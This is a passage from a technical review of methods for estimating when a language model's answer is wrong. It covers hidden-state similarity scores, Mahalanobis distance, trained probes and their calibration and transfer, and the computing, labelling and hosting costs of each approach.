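The remaining methods compare the hidden states of different layers at the same token. If the hidden states in the upper layers are largely similar, the earlier layers seem to have already determined the output.

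*FLUE* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2025) turns this agreement into a score by mixing layers at random. At each token, it takes consecutive layers whose hidden states have a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. For each entry of the vector, it draws random weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of that entry across the layers. If three layers hold 2.0, 2.1 and 2.0 for an entry, every average lies between 2.0 and 2.1, but if they hold 0.5, 2.0 and 1.0, the averages can range from 0.5 to 2.0. After a single run of the model, the output layer converts ten such mixes into ten predictions, and an entropy estimate from them becomes the token's uncertainty score.

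The method is meant to approximate Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a network over many runs and measures how much the predictions vary. The proof that the two agree holds in a limit where the layers become perfectly similar and the random weights stop varying. All the mixes would be the same in that limit, so the proof provides little evidence that the two agree under the looser conditions of the experiments. Gao and colleagues also train a small network on the sequence of token scores to get one score per answer, so only the token scores require no training.

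The table gives AUROCs for FLUE and semantic entropy. SVAMP contains elementary mathematics problems and BioASQ biomedical questions.

| Questions | FLUE, mean of eight models | Semantic entropy, mean of eight models | FLUE, Llama 3.1 8B | Semantic entropy, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.808 | 0.767 | 0.659 | 0.759 |
| Natural Questions | 0.775 | 0.751 | 0.618 | 0.748 |
| SQuAD | 0.800 | 0.754 | 0.579 | 0.756 |
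| SVAMP | 0.770 | 0.869 | 0.742 | 0.876 |
| BioASQ | 0.807 | 0.867 | 0.578 | 0.886 |

FLUE did better on general knowledge and worse on mathematics and medicine. On Llama 3.1 8B, the newest model in the test, it lost on all five sets, so its average result may not hold for later models.

In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, Bu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measure how similar each layer's hidden state is to the final layer's. They plot this similarity against depth, smooth the curve and find its sharpest bend, ignoring the first few layers. The stability score is 1 minus the variance of the similarities up to the bend, and the convergence score is the average slope after it. A token's confidence is the average of these two scores. The token confidences are then combined, using attention weights, into a score for the answer.

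Across six models and four question sets, this score had a mean AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.66 for semantic entropy. In every combination of model and question set, it beat all six methods it was compared with, which included neither EigenScore nor any distance score.

Bu and colleagues' explanation for this success is less convincing than the results. They describe the convergence score as a measure of how decisively the model commits to a token. But the score is an average slope, and because the final layer's similarity to itself is always 1, that slope depends only on the similarity at the bend and the number of layers left. If the similarity is 0.4 with ten layers to go, the score is (1 − 0.4)/10 = 0.06, whether the curve then rises steadily or swings up and down.

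The two halves also perform barely better than chance on their own, with a mean AUROC of 0.53 for stability and 0.55 for convergence. Bu and colleagues regard them as complementary, and a sum can outperform its parts if their noise cancels out. The sum's jump to 0.71 is large enough to need independent replication.

### Why the scores are not probabilities

If familiar data followed a Gaussian distribution exactly, the squared Mahalanobis distance would average d, the number of entries in the hidden state, which is 4,096 for Mistral 7B and varies with model width. Doubling the length of every embedding adds about 1.39 to EigenScore, although the answers disagree no more than before. Bu and colleagues' scores depend on how many layers follow the bend.

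A statistician could convert a Mahalanobis distance into the share of familiar inputs that lie at least as far out. This share is a probability, but it measures how rare the input is, not how likely the answer is to be wrong. Ou and colleagues' catalogue lists both Mahalanobis distances and EigenScore as methods evaluated for ranking, not for calibration.

The few available figures show poor calibration. In the click experiment, some hidden-state scores had an ECE above 0.40 even after recalibration, though the one that ranked errors best never did. Gao and colleagues report ECEs of 0.25 to 0.42 for FLUE in a test that substituted another model's hidden states.

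### Distorted distances and the choice of layer

Embeddings can be nearly parallel because they share a large component. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their mean leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Scores that rely on raw cosine similarity, including both layer methods, can therefore miss real differences. Mahalanobis distance avoids this problem by subtracting the mean. EigenScore avoids it only partly because Chen and colleagues subtract each embedding's own average entry instead of the average over all answers. As a result, one of the eigenvalues mostly reflects what the answers have in common.

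Mahalanobis distance has a different weakness, because it requires inverting the covariance matrix. Each hidden state has 4,096 entries, but a matrix estimated from 1,000 examples, as in the text benchmark, has variance in at most 999 directions, so it has no inverse unless the developer adds a correction or reduces the number of dimensions. More examples don't fully solve this, because inversion magnifies small errors. If the true variance in some direction is 0.0004 and the estimate is 0.0001, deviations in that direction count four times as much as they should.

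*Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) warns of this sensitivity and proposes principal component analysis as a remedy, keeping the directions that together explain at least 95 percent of the variance. But an input that is unusual only in a discarded direction will then look ordinary.

Results also depend on which layer and token the vector comes from. Chen and colleagues found that EigenScore worked much better with layers near the middle than with early or final ones, and better with the last token of the answer than with an average over all tokens. The last token can draw on the whole answer through attention, while an average also includes words that don't contribute to any claim. Bu and colleagues found that neighbouring layers become less similar just before the output, and suggest that the model is then narrowing its representation to the next token. This might explain why the final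 layers contain less information about the whole answer.

No single layer is best for every model, and *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* searches for the best one separately for each model and dataset. Comparing layers by how well they detect errors requires answers already marked right or wrong. A fixed rule, such as always taking the middle layer, needs no labels but may miss the best layer.

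## Can a probe trained on activations tell when a model is wrong?

A developer can use the same labels that help in choosing a layer to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a hidden state whether an answer is right. On questions like those in its training set, a probe is usually better than token probabilities at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and its output can be close to calibrated. Both advantages tend to shrink on unfamiliar questions, where probes often miss errors that the model makes consistently.

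### The recipe

1. Ask the model several thousand questions and save its answers.
2. Mark each answer right (1) or wrong (0), usually by comparing it with a reference answer.
3. Save the hidden state h at one chosen layer and token for each answer.
4. Fit the weights w and the constant b so that p = sigmoid(w·h + b) predicts the labels.

The vector w has one weight for each entry of the hidden state h, and w·h is the weighted sum of those entries. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It maps 0 to 0.5, 2 to 0.88 and −2 to 0.12.

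The fit usually minimises log loss, which is −log p for a right answer and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one. This is the same proper scoring rule that favours calibration in base models, so a probe's output is meant to be a probability, unlike a distance or an entropy. If the fit puts no penalty on b, the average output on the training set equals the share of right answers, because otherwise shifting b would lower the loss.

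A probe's probabilities may not be well calibrated on new questions. A probe trained on hidden states with 4,096 entries has 4,096 weights, often fitted to only a few thousand answers, so it can pick up accidental patterns and return probabilities that are too extreme. Developers limit this by penalising large weights.

Researchers choose the layer and token mostly by trial and error. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes at every layer and kept the one that did best on a validation set (labelled answers kept out of training). Middle to later layers often worked best. A probe that reads the last token of the question predicts success before the model has written anything, so it gives every answer to that question the same score. Reading the last token of the answer instead lets the probe score each answer separately.

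### From true statements to semantic entropy

SAPLMA, an early probe of this kind, was trained on a language model's activations for statements supplied to the model, not generated by it. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 true and false sentences, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", on six topics. The probe was a small neural network rather than a single weighted sum, and they always tested it on a topic left out of its training.

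SAPLMA's accuracy with the best layer averaged 71 percent for OPT-6.7B and 83 percent for Llama 2 7B, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For Llama 2, accuracy ranged from 69 percent on chemical elements to 92 percent on cities. The same classifier reached only 54 percent with embeddings from BERT, an older text encoder, so the wording of the sentences probably explains little of the result.

Kadavath and colleagues had earlier trained a model to predict whether it could answer a question. They added an output called P(IK), for "probability that I know", and read it at the last token of the question. To get the labels, they sampled 30 answers per question. If 21 of the 30 are right, the log loss is smallest when P(IK) is 0.7. P(IK) is therefore trained to predict how often the model answers a question correctly, not whether a particular answer is correct.

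Both methods need answers or statements labeled as true or false. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) removed this requirement in *Semantic Entropy Probes* by training a probe to predict semantic entropy, the spread of meanings among sampled answers. For each training question, they saved the hidden state from one ordinary answer, then sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They split the entropies into low and high groups at the cutoff that made the values within each group as similar as possible. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state, so the trained probe needs no extra samples.

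The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. In one test with Llama 2 7B, Kossen's team added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. The model's accuracy rose from 26 to 78 percent, and the true semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy had clustered around 0.9 without the passages, and it also fell when they were added, even though the probe's training data contained no such passages.

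Kossen and colleagues compared semantic entropy probes with probes trained on correctness. When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the two kinds ranked errors about equally well, with average differences of −2.0 to +2.8 AUROC points depending on the model. When they left the test dataset out of training, semantic entropy probes did better for every model, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. Sampling ten answers and computing semantic entropy directly worked better than either kind of probe.

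They attribute this to semantic entropy being a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside it. A correctness probe may also learn cues that hold only in its training data, such as a subject the model happens to do badly on. But a semantic entropy probe returns the probability that entropy is high, not the probability that the answer is wrong.

### Where the signal is and how far it carries

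The last token of a long answer may be a full stop far from the claim that matters. Orgad and colleagues therefore probed the exact answer tokens, which are those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct. In "The capital is Sydney.", these are the tokens of "Sydney". They prompted a second model to find these tokens.

The table gives AUROCs for two instruction-tuned models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

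| Score | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, mathematics | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit among exact answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Probe at end of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at last token of answer | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Moving the probe to the exact answer helped in all four cases, though only slightly for Llama on TriviaQA. With Llama on mathematics, the lowest logit in the exact answer beat a probe at the last token. Some of the probe's apparent lead over token-based scores in other experiments may therefore come from reading the two at different positions.

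These gains apply to the kind of task used in training. In the same experiments, probes transferred only between tasks requiring similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall. On other tasks, they did no better than scores based on logits. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several task-specific signals of truth instead of a universal one. This is compatible with SAPLMA's success on new topics, because judging whether a sentence about a city is true is much the same task as judging one about a company.

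Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, are more optimistic. They trained a supervised model on activations together with token probabilities and entropies, and report that it transfers robustly to new data. They include activations because a language model learns to predict text, so its hidden states may contain information about correctness that its token probabilities lack. By contrast, an ordinary classifier that minimises log loss perfectly already outputs the probability of the label, so its hidden layers add no further information.

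### Are the probabilities calibrated?

Much of this research reports only AUROC, which doesn't measure calibration. The available figures suggest that a probe can be well calibrated on familiar data, but that log loss alone doesn't ensure it. The probe that Ghosh and colleagues tested had an ECE of 0.050. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) trained probes to predict how often Qwen3 models would answer correctly after asking a teacher model a question. The Brier score was 0.157 for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.121 for the one with 14 billion. These scores are hard to judge without the models' accuracy, because always predicting 0.8 for a model that is right 80 percent of the time gives a Brier score of 0.16.

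To test both calibration and transfer, Cao and colleagues trained probes on 70 percent of their TriviaQA questions and computed Brier scores on the rest and on Natural Questions. They trained one probe to predict correctness, another to predict semantic entropy, and a third to predict their own confidence score, which is the probability that the model gives an answer when its sampled answers are listed as multiple-choice options. The third probe used this score as a soft label, so a confidence of 0.6 stayed 0.6 instead of being rounded up to 1.

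On TriviaQA, the soft-label probe and the correctness probe did about equally well. On Natural Questions, the soft-label probe was substantially better than the other two. The Brier score puts the semantic entropy probe at a disadvantage because that probe's output isn't a probability of being right or wrong. The correctness probe's output is, so its result is better evidence that correctness training transfers poorly. Soft labels also have limits. With Qwen2.5-32B, the confidence score itself had a Brier score of 0.084 on TriviaQA and 0.160 on Natural Questions, so even a probe that imitated it perfectly would do worse on Natural Questions.

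A change of text can distort a probe's probabilities. Azaria and Mitchell applied their probe, SAPLMA, to 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7B. Human judges labelled 48.6 percent of them true, but SAPLMA classified about 70 percent as true. If its probabilities had been calibrated, a cutoff of 0.5 would have given the highest accuracy, but the best cutoffs were between 0.81 and 0.91, depending on the layer. For the most accurate layer, moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.88 raised accuracy from 64 to 71 percent.

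Azaria and Mitchell suggest that the generated sentences were less clearly true or false than the training sentences. For example, the judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, although it is true in winter. The cutoffs are also rough, since each came from only about 74 sentences. Still, with an error this large, a SAPLMA output of 0.8 should not be read as an 80 percent chance that such a sentence is true.

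### Long answers at a bank

In *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the bank Capital One describe a probe that determines whether customer-support staff see an answer. Llama 3.1 8B writes the answers from retrieved documents. Because a long answer may contain several claims, the probe passes the activations at every answer token, in order, through a small recurrent network. The labels came from staff feedback and expert review.

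The probe had an AUROC of 0.772, against 0.663 for a score based on token probabilities. At a cutoff of 0.5, the system withheld 29.9 percent of its answers, and accuracy among the displayed answers rose from 90 to 95 percent. That means that out of every 100 answers, it withheld roughly 6 of the 10 wrong ones and about 24 of the 90 right ones. This may be a good trade for a bank, where a wrong answer can do more harm than a missing one.

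The scores from Huang and colleagues' method are useful for ranking answers but far too low as probabilities of being right, although the paper claims superior calibration. In its results at different cutoffs, answers scoring below 0.1 made up 14.4 percent of the total, and about two thirds of them were right. About nine in ten answers scoring from 0.1 to 0.5 were right. Even if every score were at the top of its 0.1-wide bin, the expected calibration error (ECE) would be at least 0.19.

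The mix of right and wrong answers in training may be part of the reason. The researchers sampled both positive and negative feedback, so wrong answers may have been more common in training than in use. If half the answers are wrong in training but only a tenth are wrong in use, the true odds of being right are nine times the probe's odds. An output of 0.5 should then be 0.9, and 0.1 should be 0.5. The method's penalty on the gap between average confidence and accuracy can't correct for this difference because it is computed on the training data.

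### Knowledge of error, or of difficulty?

A probe can score well without detecting anything about the particular answer. Suppose a model is right on 90 percent of geography questions and 40 percent of medical ones, with equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only the subject, and outputs 0.9 or 0.4, is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.77. But it does not help find the wrong answers within either subject, and it will be miscalibrated on a third subject.

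Several experiments suggest that much of what probes detect is information already available in the prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe on the hidden state with classifiers that used only features of the prompt, including the question's category. At predicting correctness, the probe did 2.4 percentage points better than the best of these classifiers overall, but 2.5 points worse within a category of obscure questions. Both differences are within the noise. At predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up, the probe did 7.4 points better than a classifier based on the prompt's words. The paper's explanation is that the model itself computes the decision to refuse, whereas correctness depends on the world.

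Other models can also predict a model's errors. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) found that a language model generally predicts the correctness of its own answers no better than an unrelated model does. In *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*, probes on a weaker model's embeddings of the questions predicted whether a stronger model would answer correctly, with an AUROC of up to 0.834 on TriviaQA and 0.643 on MMLU. Those probes never used the stronger model's activations, so they must have relied on properties of the question.

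*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that 202 surface features predicted a model's verdict on its own TriviaQA answers with an AUROC of 0.564, close to chance. The features also added nothing to a baseline that included log-probabilities and verbalised confidence. But the study mainly predicted how the model judged or changed its answers, so surface features might still predict whether the original answer was right.

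A stricter test compares right and wrong answers to the same question, which holds topic and difficulty fixed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) ran this test on models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly, probing them before they stated an answer. Across different questions, a probe on hidden states alone had an AUROC of 0.683, barely above the 0.681 for log-probabilities and question features. But within a question, the probe scored the right answer higher in 74 percent of pairs, compared with 52 percent for log-probabilities and question features.

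The test had only 73 pairs, and the probe may have detected how close the model was to finishing rather than whether its answer was right. In a second set of 237 pairs, the right answer came later in the text than the wrong one 78 percent of the time. Hidden states seem to contain information beyond the difficulty of the question, but these results don't establish that the information is about whether an answer is wrong.

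### Errors made confidently

A probe has the most trouble with errors that the model produces in the same way as correct answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The association between Obama and Chicago is real and gives the right answer to a question about where he studied, but the wrong one here. For an obscure person, the model may have no strong association and produce a plausible city.

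To separate the two kinds of error, they blocked the model's attention to the name and measured how much its predictions changed. They called a wrong answer "associated" if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. For Llama 3 8B, a probe at the last token distinguished unassociated errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but its AUROC for associated errors was only 0.69. The AUROC for token probability was 0.86 on unassociated errors and 0.49 on associated ones, which is no better than guessing.

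Some of this gap is unavoidable because the grouping sorts errors by how closely their internal processing resembles that of right answers. Associated errors are still a practical problem, since they made up 14 percent of all answers about the most popular subjects, compared with 1 percent for the least popular. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, and recommend checking facts against outside sources.

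Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model learned to predict, before answering, the probability it would give to the correct option. The training adjusted small matrices added inside the model as well as a linear output, so it went further than an ordinary probe. It minimised squared error, which also favours accurate probabilities.

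After training, the correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy averaged 0.73 on subjects left out of training, compared with 0.04 for the confidence that the untrained models stated in words. The researchers then compared the trained models' confidence with output consistency, which is 1 minus the ratio of the answer distribution's entropy to its maximum possible entropy. Consistency is high whenever the model strongly favours one option, whether or not that option is correct.

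For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, trained confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical test covered new specialities. Models trained on arithmetic went back to tracking consistency when tested on science or medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions got further from the training data.

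This helps explain why semantic entropy probes transfer well, since they learn a form of consistency from the start. But if training on accuracy also teaches a model to track consistency, correctness probes should transfer about as well, and they transfer poorly. The difference may lie in the training, because Kossen and colleagues left the language model unchanged, whereas Yax and colleagues adjusted it over roughly 80,000 to 100,000 steps and found that it began to track consistency early in training and accuracy later.

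If a confidence score tracks consistency, no cutoff can separate confident errors from confident correct answers. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its consistency, and so its confidence score, is 0.88 whichever option is correct. That slightly underestimates the model's accuracy of 0.97 if the favoured option is right, but greatly overestimates its accuracy of 0.01 if that option is wrong. In the medical test, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence never fell below 0.25, the level of random guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was near zero.

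Yax and colleagues tested fairly small models that answered without written reasoning, so larger or reasoning models may behave differently. Their arithmetic results also show that confident errors can sometimes be detected. Training on labels from closely related questions can help identify where a model tends to be wrong, but the benefit is limited to similar questions. For instance, a hospital that trains a probe on cardiology answers can't assume it will catch confident mistakes in ophthalmology.

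## What do these methods cost in computation, labels and hosting?

Descriptions of the resources needed for white-box scores range from negligible to heavy. *UQLM* (2025), a paper about a toolkit for uncertainty scores, states that likelihood scores from a single generation add no latency or generation cost. This is because the model has already returned the token probabilities, according to the toolkit's documentation, CVS Health's *White-Box Scorers*. Kang and colleagues, however, write of the "heavy resource demands" of full white-box access. The two claims hardly conflict, because Kang and colleagues don't count token probabilities as white-box access.

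Cost ratings can also mislead by combining the work a developer does once with the computation each answer requires. Ou and colleagues rate a method as low-cost if it needs at most one model call, medium if it needs several, and high if it needs training. Semantic entropy probes therefore get the same high rating as an ensemble of separately trained models, although a trained probe can score an answer in a few milliseconds. EigenScore is rated low-cost, although it needs about ten sampled answers. The table separates one-time requirements from per-answer ones.

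| Family | Extra generations per answer | Extra models | Extra memory | Data needed first | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood scores | 0 | none | negligible | none | logprobs |
| P(True) | 1, very short | none | negligible | none | logprobs |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0 | entailment model | the second model's weights | none | logprobs, including alternatives |
| Semantic entropy | 5 to 10 | entailment model | the second model's weights | none | text, or text and logprobs |
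| EigenScore | about 10 | none | one vector per answer | none | hidden states |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0 | none | 67 MB per layer at a width of 4,096 | familiar texts, unlabelled | hidden states |
| Correctness probe | 0 | small classifier | usually negligible | often thousands of labelled answers | hidden states |
| LoRA ensemble, Laplace-LoRA | one run per set of weights | adapters | adapters | fine-tuning data | weights |
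| Verbalised confidence | 0, or 1 very short | none | none | none | text |

Recalibrating any score requires labelled answers, in addition to whatever the score itself requires. Mahalanobis distance needs no labels, but *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* still groups it with the training-based methods because a developer must fit it to a separate dataset before using it.

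### The price of sampling

Drawing n answers takes n generations. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) gives the September price of GPT-6.1 Sol as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A question with 1,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output costs $0.002 + $0.020 = $0.022, so ten samples cost $0.22. A service that answers a million such questions a month would pay $220,000 with ten samples per question, instead of $22,000 with one. Drawing the samples in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't lower the price.

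Long reasoning makes sampling much more expensive, because the provider charges for the reasoning as output. Müller and colleagues found that Qwen3 averaged 6,827 tokens per response on graduate-level science questions. At Sol's prices, a response of that length would cost $0.07, and ten samples would cost $0.70. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample, and ten samples of that length would cost about $6.

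The next step is to compare the samples for meaning. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. Comparing each new answer with only the first member of each group reduces the 45 comparisons to 9 if all ten answers agree, but not if they all differ. A small entailment model can make these comparisons cheaply, but a large model behind an API may not. If each comparison includes two 2,000-token answers, 45 comparisons use 180,000 input tokens and cost $0.36 at Sol's prices, which is more than the samples themselves cost. Comparing only the final answers, without the reasoning, avoids most of this cost.

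Sampling takes even more computation with agents, because they call the model at every step. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the computation grows with the number of samples times the number of steps. Drawing ten samples at each step of a 30-step task takes 300 calls instead of 30.

### Measured running times

In *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) timed 15 scores on six open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three sets of short factual questions. They drew five extra samples for the scores that need them. The table shows the extra running time relative to plain generation and the mean AUROC across the 18 combinations of model and dataset.

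| Score | Mean extra time | Range | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.05% | 0.01–0.13% | 0.76 |
| Semantic token clustering | 2.8% | 0.5–7.3% | 0.81 |
| SAR, token weighting only | 17% | 9–25% | 0.74 |
| P(True) | 17% | 7–40% | 0.65 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 136% | 62–221% | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy | 337% | 187–480% | 0.77 |

Each description of white-box methods fits some of the methods in this table. Perplexity barely increased the running time, while semantic entropy more than quadrupled it on average. EigenScore, which Ou and colleagues rate as requiring little computation, increased it by 187 to 432 percent, about as much as semantic entropy did.

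Nearly all of semantic entropy's extra time went into generating text. Predictive entropy, which uses the same samples without grouping them by meaning, added 320 percent on average, compared with 337 percent for semantic entropy, so grouping added only about 17 percentage points. Longer answers or more samples would make both generation and grouping take longer.

The extra computation didn't improve ranking in this test. The plain probability of the answer, which needs the same logprobs as perplexity, had a mean AUROC of 0.78, slightly above semantic entropy's 0.77. This may not hold elsewhere, since Ou and colleagues found the opposite order with Llama models on trivia questions.

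Gao and colleagues report a similar gap in running time. For Llama 2 7B on a sample of SQuAD questions, semantic entropy with ten samples took 76 minutes, verbalised confidence 25 minutes and their own single-pass method, FLUE, 15 minutes. Length-normalised entropy took 107 minutes, although it should have been faster than semantic entropy because it also uses ten samples but does not compare their meanings. This suggests that the two methods ran under different conditions.

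### Storing and extracting hidden states

A model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per hidden state produces 131,072 numbers for every token. At two bytes each, they take up 262 KB per token, or 262 MB per thousand tokens. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) reports 24 MB for 96 tokens from Llama 2 7B, which matches this calculation if a megabyte means 2²⁰ bytes.

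Storing every hidden state for a million answers of 500 tokens would take 131 TB. A probe that reads one layer at one token needs only 8 KB per answer, or about 8 GB for the million. To choose that layer and token, however, the developer first has to save many layers for at least a few thousand answers.

Mahalanobis distance also needs a covariance matrix. For hidden states with 4,096 entries, the matrix has 4,096² numbers, which take up 67 MB per layer in 32-bit form, or 2.1 GB for all 32 layers. Scoring one hidden state takes about 17 million multiplications, roughly 0.2 percent of what an 8-billion-parameter model needs to generate one token. Relative Mahalanobis distance needs two matrices per layer.

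Probes are fast too. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a linear probe added less than 0.7 milliseconds on each of six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, even though it read the hidden states of all layers. It predicted whether the model needed a tool rather than whether an answer was right, but the computation is the same. The hallucination probes in *Weakly Supervised Distillation* took 0.15 to 5.62 milliseconds per answer in batches, compared with 4.33 seconds to generate an answer.

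Hidden states are harder to get out of fast serving software. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in for vLLM, a popular open-source serving engine that at the time had no support for reading important internal states. Part of the difficulty is that hidden states sit in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU), and copying them to main memory can leave the GPU idle. Reading them can also disable optimisations that rely on running a fixed sequence of operations without interruption.

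Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, measured how much extracting internal data slows models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. In offline batches, the fastest existing method added 20 to 43 percent to the running time when it extracted hidden states and logits. PyTorch hooks, a common research tool, added 34 to 60 percent when they recorded seven points per layer. Hugging Face's built-in option ran out of memory with batches of 64. This is unsurprising because an 8-billion-parameter model produces about 12.7 GB of hidden states for 64 conversations of 760 tokens, the average length in one of the two datasets.

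Overhead was higher in live serving. The vLLM plug-in made users wait 10 to 15 times as long for the first token, even at one request per second, and the debugging interface of TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving engine, roughly doubled the time per token. Yu and colleagues' own software, DMI-Lib, which copies the states in the background, added only 0.4 to 6.8 percent overhead offline and about 6 percent in moderate live use.

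These tests extracted hidden states from every layer, so a probe that needs one vector per answer should cause much less delay. Still, the tests show that a probe's own running time is a poor guide to the delay it adds when deployed. If the serving engine can't return hidden states, a developer can run each finished answer through a second copy of the model. This is faster than generating the answer again, because the model can process all the tokens at once, but the second copy needs as much memory as the first.

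### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

A deep ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty by training several models separately and measuring how much their predictions differ. Five models take about five times the training, memory and computation of one. Gao and colleagues call these requirements unacceptable for language models.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, saves most of the memory and training that an ensemble of separate models needs. It freezes the original model and trains small matrices, called adapters, that modify its weights. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 numbers, 0.4 percent of the original 16.8 million. A LoRA ensemble trains several adapters for one shared model. The model still has to run once with each adapter, so an ensemble of five takes about five times as much computation per answer as a single model.

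Laplace-LoRA trains one adapter and then approximates the uncertainty in its weights with a Gaussian centred on the trained values. The Gaussian is wide in directions where changing the weights barely affects the training loss. The method averages predictions over this distribution. Ou and colleagues rate both LoRA methods as high-cost because they require fine-tuning, but didn't measure their running time. They rate several newer Bayesian methods that don't require fine-tuning as medium-cost.

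### Labels, updates and hosting

Labels can cost more than all the computation for a probe. If a specialist needs three minutes to check an answer, 5,000 labels take 250 hours. When reference answers exist, a model can do the grading far more cheaply. Cao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare each answer with its references. At GPT-6.1 Sol's prices, 5,000 such checks with 500 input tokens each would cost about $5, not counting any reasoning tokens. The grader's mistakes become errors in the labels. For agents, a label may require someone to review a whole sequence of actions.

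The developer has to repeat some of this work whenever the model changes. A probe's weights apply to particular entries of the hidden state, and further training can change what those entries represent. The questions and reference answers remain usable, but the new model must answer the questions again and someone must grade the results. Users of closed models similarly have to repeat their recalibration when the model changes. OpenAI released four models under the Sol name between 9 July and 17 November 2026. A model can also change without a new name. On 25 September, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug in two existing models and recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations.

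Reading hidden states can also add a hosting cost. A company that already serves its own open-weight model pays only for extracting the states, but one that uses an API would have to rent hardware to run another model, whose internals may not reveal much about the API model's errors. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 GB and those of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB, which is more than a single 80 GB GPU can hold.

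If a GPU rents for $3 an hour, hosting a model costs about $2,200 a month. Drawing nine extra samples through an API at $0.022 each adds $0.198 per answer, so the two costs are equal at roughly 11,000 answers a month. Below that volume, sampling is cheaper even before counting the labels and engineering time that a probe requires.

Running a second model also uses more memory. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) measured the difference for safety classifiers attached to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Total memory was 6.5 to 7.0 GB with probes on the serving model and 8.0 to 22.8 GB with a separate classifier.

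### Cheaper methods and their accuracy

**Prompt caching** reduces the price of sampling without changing the score. OpenAI charges $2.50 per million tokens to store a prompt for GPT-6.1 Sol and $0.10 per million to reuse it. In the first example, caching lowers the price of ten samples only from $0.220 to $0.203, because most of the cost is for output. With a 50,000-token document and a 200-token answer, it lowers the price from $1.02 to $0.19. Developers who run the model themselves can get similar savings by processing the prompt once for all samples. *probly* (2026), a paper about another uncertainty toolkit, treats batching and caching as central to making such methods practical.

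Fewer samples can be enough if the developer adds another signal. Del and colleagues tested three open-weight reasoning models on 17 tasks in mathematics, science and the humanities. They measured agreement among the sampled answers, the average confidence stated with the most common answer, and the mean of the two.

| Score | Samples | AUROC: mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
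| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Two samples with both signals ranked answers better than eight samples with either signal alone, with about a quarter of the computation. Using two samples instead of eight lowered AUROC by 0.042 in mathematics and by about 0.02 elsewhere. Del and colleagues didn't measure calibration, and with two samples, agreement can take only two values.

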